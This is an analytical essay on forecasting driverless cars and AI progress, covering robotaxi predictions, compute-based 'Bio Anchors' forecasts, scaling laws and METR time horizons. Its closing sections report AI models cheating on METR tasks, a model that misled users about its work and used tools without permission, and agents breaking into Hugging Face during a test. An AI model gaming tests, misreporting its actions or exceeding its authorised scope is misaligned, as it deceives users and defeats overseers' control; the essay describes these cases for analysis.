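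### Forecasts from 2012 to 2019

On 25 September 2012 the governor of California signed a law at Google's headquarters allowing tests of driverless cars on public roads (pictured in Roberts, 2015, *Sergey Brin*). Brin, Google's co-founder, said he was reluctant to "overpromise". He then said people could "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this", according to *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*. That meant 2017 at the latest. Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) reported the forecast as robot cars for everyone within five years. Waymo began driving selected members of the public around Phoenix in April 2017, but with an employee at the wheel. It opened rides without one to the general public only in October 2020. Brin's forecast, as he worded it, was therefore about three years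 too early, and robot cars are still not available to everyone.

Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, told the TED conference in March 2015 that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (MyJoyOnline). This was more an aim than a forecast, but when reporters asked him that autumn when people could buy a driverless car, he indicated four years, according to Fortune (2015), while most car executives said a decade or more. Nobody could buy one at the start of 2026, so the car executives were closer.

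In August 2016 Ford announced a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for ride sharing in 2021, in a press release reprinted by Electrek (2016). *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reports that the vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals and that Ford would sell it to consumers only later. Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 without having launched such a vehicle.

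A month after Ford's announcement, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that by 2021 "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" (IBTimes UK, *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*). He also predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025 (Fortune, 2016). Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. In November 2026 its finance chief said that robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

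Waymo (2018) announced that it would add "up to 20,000" Jaguar cars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected to build them in the first two years of production. Waymo had about 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025, and in 2026 it was giving about 71,000 rides a day, about 7% of that million.

Somebody could have doubted the forecast of a million trips a day without knowing anything about the software, because it required 50 trips a day from each car. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove about 8.2 miles for every ride they gave, nearly half of them with no passenger. At that rate, 50 rides take 408 miles, so a car would have to average 17 miles an hour, 24 hours a day, with no time to charge. The actual figure in 2026 was roughly 20 rides a day per car.

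Elon Musk, head of Tesla, made the boldest forecast on 22 April 2019. "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis," he said in a speech quoted in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He expected owners to send out their cars to earn money when they weren't using them. Tesla had no robo taxis at the end of 2020. It opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025 using about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat.

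All these forecasters were right about the direction, since cars now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Zimmer and Ford were also right about the form the change would take. Zimmer wrote that it would not come mainly through individually owned cars, according to Consumerist's *Lyft Exec* (2016), whereas Musk was counting on them.

Zimmer was wrong about the order. According to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016), he expected cars to drive fixed routes in 2017, any route at under 25 miles an hour from 2018, and later to drive without such limits. Waymo started with door-to-door trips at normal street speeds inside a limited area. It added freeways last, although they have no crossings or pedestrians and a German team had demonstrated automatic driving on a freeway in 1987. A car whose software fails to interpret a situation can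 usually stop safely in a city street, but not in a freeway lane. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, suspended them in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and resumed them at the end of July.

### What the test miles could not show

The builders had good reason to be hopeful. Google reported to California that its test drivers had to take over about 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015 and 0.2 times in 2016. A forecast that assumed the same fourfold improvement every year would have predicted a rate of about 0.01 for 2018, but the actual rate was 0.09.

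Under his 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to a reader who had offered him a ride in a Tesla. He wrote that a car's average performance doesn't include its performance in unusual situations, and that those situations were what delayed deployment. He later encountered one such situation outside his house in San Francisco. A lorry was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out into the road, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while Brooks stood in its way. He thinks any human driver would have turned round.

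Early progress can mislead even the engineers. Suppose a hundred kinds of trouble each occur once in 10,000 miles, and engineers fix each kind the first time they see it. After 100,000 miles of testing, they will have fixed practically all of them. Suppose there are also 10,000 rarer kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles. Together these still cause trouble about every 1,000 miles. The same testing will have revealed only about 1% of them, and finding 90% would take about 23 million miles.

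If there were only 100 of the rarer kinds of trouble, the car would be nearly finished after the first 100,000 miles. But in the first 5,000 miles, the engineers would expect to find about 39 kinds of trouble in this case and 44 in the other case, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. They may understand every part of the car and still not know how many kinds of trouble can happen on streets.

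Measuring reliability also gets slower as the car improves. If a car fails on average once in N miles, the chance that it drives M miles without failing is e^(−M/N), which falls to 5% when M is 3N. So to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in N miles, engineers need 3N miles with no failures, or about 4.7N miles with one failure. The table assumes 100 test cars that each drive 200 miles a day.

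| To show fewer than one failure in | Miles needed without a failure | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 1.5 days |
| 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 15 days |
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 5 months |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 4 years |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 41 years |

Each tenfold gain in reliability takes ten times as much driving to confirm, and a major change to the software may mean starting again. When Urmson gave his four-year estimate, Google's cars had driven themselves a little over a million miles. Even a perfect record over that distance would have ruled out only failure rates higher than about one per 350,000 miles, while American roads see about one death for every 80 million miles driven.

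Waymo can now measure much rarer events because it has so many cars in service. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). By Waymo's own count, its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on about 180 crashes, so luck can't explain the gap. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because human drivers at the national rate would have caused only three or four over the same distance.

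Waymo was able to open before its software could handle every rare situation, because people can help the cars remotely. Brooks thinks the result falls short of what the companies promised. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he wrote that the cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. The regulator's data suggest they need it less often. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles, though this count may not include questions people answer while a car is moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

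This help can itself fail in a rare situation. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights and programmed the cars to treat them as stop signs, but occasionally to request confirmation from a person. This had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights, and so many requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions.

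### Evans's doubt and Brooks's dates

In 2020 Evans suggested that the builders' approach might not lead to driverless cars. He said machine learning had produced cars that worked "pretty well but not well enough", and that the last 10% might take 90% of the effort and require a different approach. He compared the builders to Maxim, waiting for a better engine. A few months later Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix. Waymo has since replaced much of its software, but its cars still combine laser sensors, detailed maps and machine learning, so the approach did work for taxis in a mapped area. Evans was right about the effort, which took more years and billions of dollars. His doubt may still prove justified for a car that can drive anywhere without help.

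Brooks had given longer dates on 1 January 2018, most of them in the form "no earlier than".

| Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marked stops only, in one major US city | 2021 | Waymo went straight to door-to-door rides |
| In 10 major cities | 2025 | 2026, with remote helpers |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 metropolitan areas by October 2026 |
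| Any pick-up and drop-off point within part of a major city | 2032 | San Francisco by 2024, with remote helpers |

His forecasts were far more accurate than the executives'. In 2019 he answered Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis with "My prediction: zero." He had also collected 20 of the executives' forecasts, 18 of them due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late.

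But "no earlier than" forecasts are much easier to get right. A forecast that something won't happen before 2028 is right if it happens in 2030, in 2090 or never. Brooks also predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. That forecast could be wrong if cities were slow, and he now says it is in grave danger. He admitted that San Francisco had something that looked and felt like door-to-door service eight years earlier than he had predicted, although the cars had human help and didn't always stop where he wanted. He also wrongly expected taxis with marked stops in 50 cities before door-to-door rides in one.

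In mid-2026 Brooks declared his 50-city forecast correct ahead of time, even counting taxis with remote helpers. He argued in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo would double from five cities to ten that year and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. By October it was in 15 metropolitan areas, so it needed to grow only a little over threefold to reach 50. Some of those areas also contain several of the hundred biggest cities, such as Mesa and Chandler near Phoenix. He will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected. In January he had also noted that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow, but it opened in one, Denver, in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

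Brooks knows a great deal about how robots work, but his advantage over the executives seems to have come from basing his dates on how fast new technologies had spread during his 42 years in the field. This is an outside view, though he needed an insider's memory to form it. He had been in the audience, for example, when the German team announced its freeway demonstration. His engineering judgement was less reliable. He expected cities to modify their roads for driverless cars, but so far Waymo has expanded mainly by mapping ordinary streets. In *My Early Experience with Self Driving Cars* he still thinks modifying the roads would have been quicker.

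Urmson, one of the best-informed people in the industry, became much more cautious after he left Google to run his own company, Aurora. In June 2019 he expected "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. His five-year forecast was right, since Waymo had about 700 cars in 2024. But three months earlier he had expected tens of thousands within the same five years, according to an interview quoted by a reader of Brooks's blog.

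### What an early date was worth

Musk made his forecast at an event for investors, as CBS News reported in *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. Within weeks, Tesla had raised more than $2 billion. Tesla had also been selling a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 (Deccan Chronicle, 2019), and forecasting a distant date would have made the feature harder to sell. Lyft pays drivers a large part of each fare, so it had a reason to tell investors that it would soon not need them.

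Early dates can also serve as targets. Brin joked in 2012 that the audience could see his engineers "stressing" as he answered the question about dates. A manager may reasonably set a target that the team is unlikely to meet, but an outsider who takes it for a forecast will be misled.

Commercial interest doesn't fully explain these forecasts. Ford's investments, including $75 million in a maker of laser sensors, suggest that its managers partly believed its forecast. Urmson said publicly that driverless cars would take decades to spread everywhere, even though Aurora also needed investors. The car executives who said "a decade or more" in 2015 had an interest in a late date, because they sold cars that people drove. Since nobody could count the rare situations, engineers could honestly defend a wide range of dates, and executives could choose the one that suited them.

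An outsider can now check such dates against a record. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. If they keep growing tenfold every two years, Waymo will reach its million trips a day around the end of 2028. But its rides in California were only 50% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and at that rate it would reach a million in about 2033. Which rate is the better guide depends largely on how quickly Waymo can expand to new cities and how many people in its existing ones still want to switch.

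## AI forecasts drawn from computing power and test results

Anyone can check a forecast about robotaxis by counting rides, but human-level AI has no equivalent count, so forecasters have extrapolated from other measures. Some compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain. Others extended trends in AI models' errors or in the length of task that a model can complete.

### Computing power and the brain

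In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the work of a human retina, and that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much, or ten trillion calculations a second. Extrapolating from past improvement, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The supercomputer arrived on time, and a $1,000 graphics card was fast enough by 2019, eleven years earlier than he expected for a personal computer.

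Moravec forecast computer hardware well, but human-level AI did not arrive with it, whichever date he meant for the AI. People often say he predicted it for 2010, which would make him badly wrong. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay against such forecasts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the 2010 date was for the hardware. He thought Moravec expected the large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030. Another reader pointed out that Moravec's book predicted robots would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038.

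Moravec had left out the computing needed to train an AI model, which is vastly more than the finished model uses in a second. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, included it in her 2020 report, usually called "Bio Anchors". She estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford it.

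She estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many. She had no direct evidence of how much computing it would take to train one, so she used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, which are described by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. The lifetime anchor is all the computing a brain does before the age of 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so this comes to about 10²⁴ calculations, which she raised a great deal because machines learn less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor is all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons.

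Three more anchors start from an artificial neural network with about the brain's processing power and estimate how many examples it would need for training. They differ in how much experience each example contains. Suppose the network does 10¹⁶ calculations per second of experience and needs ten trillion examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10²⁹ calculations. If the network has to act for a day before it gets feedback, training takes nearly 10³⁴. The last anchor bases the network's size on that of the human genome.

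Cotra divided 90% of the weight among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. Then she projected the price of computing, the money companies would spend on it, and the reduction in computing needed as training methods improved. Her median date was about 2052.

A simplified version of the forecast shows how the method produces a date. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. If transformative AI needs 10³³, it will take ten billion times as many. If effective computing (the amount companies can afford, adjusted for better methods) grows 3.6-fold a year, it will reach that level after 18 years, in 2038. Cotra's date was later largely because she expected the growth in spending to slow, and because some of her anchors implied far more than 10³³ calculations.

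### A spaceship as big as the Moon

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought it was worthless to forecast human-level AI by matching computers' computing power to the brain's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We can see why that would be silly, because we know how cells and chips use energy. But in his view, forecasters who match amounts of computation don't know how the brain uses it or how a future AI will.

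Yudkowsky also denied that better methods could be treated as steadily reducing the computing a task needs. *Hans Moravec*, an archive of posts by the blogger Scott Alexander, records how he tested the idea against the past. If the computing needed for a task halves every two or three years, then somebody with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing should have been able to reproduce anything that AI could do in 2021. But in 2006 researchers did not yet know how to train networks with many layers, and he thought no multiple of that size would have been enough.

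Alexander offered his own comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). He imagined a Victorian scientist trying to forecast when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a ship will too once it is as big as the Moon. Ships passed 100 metres in length around 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, with the Great Eastern, and the scientist assumes that length doubles every 18 years. The passage, as reproduced in *Katja Grace*, another page of the same archive, gives the Moon's width as 350,000 metres, about a tenth of the real figure. That is 1,750 times the length of the Great Eastern, or 10.8 doublings, so the scientist forecasts spaceships in 2052. Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to match Cotra's year.

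The scientist wrongly assumes that spaceflight depends on size, when it depends on somebody working out how rockets work. Cotra had better grounds for her forecast, because by 2020 AI researchers had seen models improve for years as they trained them with more computing. No Victorian had seen ships come any closer to flying as they got longer. But the comparison does count against the threshold she chose. Just as nothing about the Moon makes its diameter the size a spaceship has to be, nothing known about the brain makes its computing the amount an AI needs.

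Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave the best defence of using computing power to forecast AI, in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing power was more likely to have produced most of the progress. More computing power also let researchers run more experiments, which helped them find new methods.

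Chess allows a partial test, because people can run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Christiano estimated that a modern program would have let somebody win the 1995 world computer championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing, and modern hardware for far less than a thousandth. Hardware made the larger difference, which favours Shulman. But software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any machine. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noticed that the newer programs also played better on old hardware. Programmers in the past would have used them if they had thought of them, so a lack of ideas must have been part of what held chess back.

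If progress depends on new ideas, it is unclear whether the forecast date should be earlier or later. Yudkowsky thought it should be earlier, since many people were looking for a better method and somebody would probably find one before 2050. Another of Alexander's readers agreed that new ideas were needed but thought 2052 should be a lower bound. He compared Cotra's method to forecasting the arrival of fusion power by asking when factories could make the magnets.

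### Where the report went wrong

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He used a report card by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's calculation against figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, which is impressive because spending on that scale looked outlandish in 2020. They had expected better methods to cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 1.3 a year, and the real factor was about 3. That gap accounts for roughly three-quarters of their error on a logarithmic scale.

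In the simplified calculation, growth of 10.7-fold a year closes the ten-billion-fold gap in just under ten years, in 2030. Crox also gets 2030 when he runs Davidson's full model with the new figures.

The report's worst number, its rate of algorithmic progress, was the one closest to the engineering. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and took her figure mainly from one study of image classifiers. In that study, the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years for most of her anchors, because researchers had been working directly on that kind of test and nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. Keeping the 16-month figure would have helped only modestly. It implies that methods improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the simple calculation then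 ends in 2035.

Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Someone who trained large models might have guessed this, but the correction to the number came from a longer record of training efficiency, which people can keep without knowing why any method works. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, guessed in 2022 that progress would be faster than Cotra thought, and he had two more years of data. The blogger Nostalgebraist had found the weak point without any new data, by noticing which of her numbers had the least evidence behind it.

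One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that Cotra had settled on her conclusion first. If she had used a higher figure for improvements in methods, the reader suggested, she might have adjusted other inputs to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because she had relied on the only such study available to her and most of her other inputs held up. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040, in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply a higher figure for improvements in methods. This shows that she had room to adjust other inputs, but not that she used it to reach a preferred date, and such a suspicion is very hard to test.

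Alexander also says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but that is premature. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey still gave 2050, though the survey used a different definition and its panel has tended to be too cautious. Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but it is too early to tell whether her date is. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, is also premature in declaring Yudkowsky the winner. He argued for an earlier date than Cotra's but declined to name a year, which he called "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", so his forecast can be tested only on whether her date is too late.

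Cotra's colleague Karnofsky defended the report on his blog Cold Takes with claims that needed fewer of its assumptions. One was that models comparable in size to the human brain would probably appear for the first time within about a decade. That is a much safer claim than a prediction of when such models would do what a brain does.

### Average error and particular abilities

Cotra could estimate how many examples a huge network would need because researchers had found scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and training. The best-known version comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind:

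L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. L is the model's average error when predicting the next token. E is the part of that error that would remain however large the model or its training text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and got E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

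Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much data, the formula predicts an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about a hundred times the computing and lower the predicted error to 1.81. At an error of 1.94, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 14%, and at 1.81 it gives 16%. Those percentages don't show whether the larger model can write a working program.

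Forecasts of a model's average error are very good. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers predicted the model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They also predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems. But the researchers reported that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one test of judging whether a bet had been sensible, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did almost perfectly.

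Test results are hard to forecast from partly because steady improvement on the steps of a task can look like a sudden leap on the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. A forecaster who had only the early scores on the task would have seen almost no sign of this improvement.

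Using a smoother measure than success or failure solves only part of this problem. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and two colleagues at New York University reanalysed published attempts to forecast performance on particular tests from scaling laws. They found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of the cases. In the others, scores jumped, fluctuated or fell, and a seemingly minor change to the set-up could alter the pattern.

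Engineers have had to correct even the laws for average error. OpenAI's 2020 version implied that a laboratory with more computing power should spend most of it on a bigger model. Hoffmann's team found in the Chinchilla study that model size and the amount of training text should grow together, and blamed the difference mainly on a setting that earlier researchers had not adjusted to the length of training. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla data and moved E, the error that would remain with unlimited model size and text, from 1.69 to about 1.82. Like the ceiling of an S-curve, E matters most in the long run but is hard to estimate from early data.

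### Tasks measured in hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures something closer to usefulness. It times skilled people on software tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. Task length is the time a person takes, and the model may need only minutes for a four-hour task.

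From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Late June 2026 was about 10.6 months after that release, or 1.5 doublings at the seven-month rate, which gives a horizon of about 10 hours. But progress had looked faster since 2024, and the same calculation with other published rates gives very different results.

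| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Forecast for late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 10 hours |
| 4 months | Several estimates made in 2026 | 22 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January fit to models since 2024 | 44 hours |

In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often passed tasks in ways the rules didn't allow. Depending on how METR counted this cheating, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The first figure implies a doubling every 6.4 months since GPT-5, the second every 2.5 months and the third every 1.7 months or less. METR called none of the three horizons robust. We therefore can't tell from the June test which line was right, even though the lines were more than a factor of four apart.

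Earlier measurements were closer to the faster rates. METR estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, compared with 10 hours on the four-month line and 6.5 on the seven-month line. But METR's first estimate for that model had a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours, which is consistent with every line in the table. In May, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

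The reason is that very few of the tasks are that long. Suppose there are ten sixteen-hour tasks, and a model that solves five of them has a horizon of sixteen hours. With the same shape of curve as in the example above, a model that solves seven has a horizon of 37 hours. If that model cheats, whether its horizon is 16 or 37 hours may depend on how somebody scores two tasks. Changing the set of tasks also changes the estimate. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes, then at 214 minutes with the revised set.

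For this forecast, then, the useful technical knowledge was about the test. Someone who understood every layer of GPT-5.6 Sol but not how METR graded it would have been no better able to interpret the result than someone who only knew how to extend a trend line.

Even so, people have extended the line a long way. In the discussion of his 2026 post, Alexander put the horizon at about six hours with a doubling every five months, and said that five more years would bring it to months or years of work. Five years at that rate is twelve doublings, which would bring the horizon to nearly 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. When a reader called this tracing a trendline, Alexander answered that one needs a particular reason to expect a slowdown rather than a speed-up. That seems right for the next doubling or two, but over twelve doublings the forecast extends far past anything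 METR can now measure. It also depends on the assumption that a project that takes a person years differs only in length from one that takes an afternoon.

Some forecasters have begun to use other evidence. The group behind *AI 2027* had used METR's horizon to date the "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. A model can't raise a company's revenue by tampering with a test, but both measures are still records of performance and use.

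### The faster progress of 2024

Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into a single index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on this index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. A forecast made that spring by extending the earlier trend would have been too low ever since.

The obvious explanation is reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in preview in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o. o1 did better when it had more time, so using more computing while answering could now bring some of the improvement that had previously come only from training.

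This explanation can still hold even though o1 was released in September, five months after the bend in April. Suppose o1 raised the index by three points at once, and progress then ran at 15 points a year instead of 8. A line through the models before o1 and another through those after it would cross five months before its release, which puts the bend in April even though nothing happened then. Other causes, such as better training data, may well have contributed, and a chart of the index can't separate them.

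At least one insider had described the mechanism in advance. Noam Brown, who had built programs that beat professionals at poker, announced when he joined OpenAI in July 2023 that he would try to make the methods behind such programs general. He wrote that letting a Go program ponder before each move had improved it as much as roughly 100,000 times more training would have, and that if the same could be done with language, there might one day be models a thousand times better than GPT-4. He was right about the direction and form of the advance, but he gave no date beyond "one day". The facts about Go and poker were public, so an outsider could have made the same forecast, but only by knowing what made those programs strong. A chart of past language models would not have shown this, because those models had never worked that way.

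A forecaster who watched only training would have been badly misled about OpenAI's next models. By an estimate quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, GPT-5 took only two or three times as much computing to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the last. The reply concludes that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander grants that there was a kink in the trend but thinks it was too small to matter in a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply partly agrees with him, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how long they can usefully get. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also notes that this kind of scaling turned out smaller than people had believed.

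Alexander seems right that nothing replaced the old approach, since reasoning models are still large language models and need enormous amounts of training. But his defence is a little too easy, because almost any new idea can be counted afterwards as a saving in computing, and so as part of the "algorithmic progress" term already in the forecast. That term is useful to a forecaster only if somebody can estimate it beforehand, and it was the number Cotra got most wrong.

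Forecasting remained difficult even with knowledge of reasoning models. By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, with ready access to the time horizons and more than a year of reasoning models to study. She published predictions for the year on 14 January. In early March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones about software already felt much too conservative.

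## Where the comparison between AI and vehicles fails

The Wright brothers could explain how their 1903 airplane turned, because they had designed its wings to twist, but nobody at an AI company can explain in the same detail how its latest model writes a working program. This is one of several differences that make vehicles a doubtful guide to AI. Some of these differences give a forecaster reason to learn more engineering, while others give reason to study economics or politics.

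### Systems that nobody designed in detail

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges writes that AI engineers know the recipe for making a model. They choose how to arrange the grids of numbers that make up the model, which text to train it on, and what counts as an error. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Nobody chooses the final numbers or can tell from the recipe what they will do. Gyges accepts that a model is "just statistics", but in the sense that a river is just water, which tells us almost nothing about any particular river.

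Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained model does something. One of their clearest results is that models that learned arithmetic from text seem to place numbers on something like a set of dials, and to add by turning them. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, turning nine places on from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

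Researchers still cannot explain most of what models do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, the method captured only part of the model's calculation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse.

Interpretability can also reveal some general tendencies. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three that succeeded could examine both the model's internals and its training data. The fourth could examine neither, so we can't tell how much the internals helped. *The Assistant Axis* (Christina Lu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a pattern of activity in three openly available models that tracked how far each was behaving as a helpful assistant rather than as some other character. Keeping this activity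 within its normal range roughly halved the number of harmful answers the models gave to prompts meant to draw them out of that role. A tool like this can find a tendency that researchers have thought to look for, but it can't list everything a model has learned.

Builders of vehicles haven't always understood their machines either. The Wrights chose their wing shapes by testing well over a hundred small models in a wind tunnel, years before Ludwig Prandtl published a satisfactory theory of wings. They could measure lift without being able to derive it, much as AI engineers can with test scores. The contrast between vehicles and AI is also weaker for driverless cars, which depend on learned software.

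The lack of a blueprint for AI strengthens the case for forecasting its capabilities from past performance, because engineers who can't explain how a model works must also rely on its scores. But predicting how a model will fail in an untested situation requires more technical knowledge than anyone has. Gyges suspects that some of this knowledge will never exist, because a very efficient model may have no accurate explanation simpler than the model itself.

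### What an agent does on the way

Drivers decide where cars go, so a chart of top speeds doesn't have to include that. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, makes many decisions along the way without asking anyone. Its behavior depends on tendencies it acquired in training, and capability curves don't measure those tendencies.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, it wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, gave up less often and handled complex jobs alone. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it could also carry on without asking permission and use outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. In late September OpenAI decided not to release it.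 Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off", since OpenAI wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task gets hard.

The good and bad changes may have been partly the same change. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and meets an obstacle in 100 of them. Of these obstacles, 80 are ordinary difficulties, such as a broken link, and 20 are deliberate restrictions. An agent that gives up at half the obstacles of each kind finishes 950 tasks and breaks 10 restrictions. One that never gives up finishes all 1,000 and breaks 20. Users would want an agent that finishes 980 and breaks none, but a test that counts only finished tasks would rank it below the one that never gives up.

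Conduct doesn't simply get worse as capability grows, either. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. So capability rose twice in a row, but the models got better at staying within scope the first time and worse the second. Two steps, both judged by OpenAI, are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that a forecaster can't predict conduct from capability alone. Bad conduct can have serious consequences. In July 2026, during a security test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

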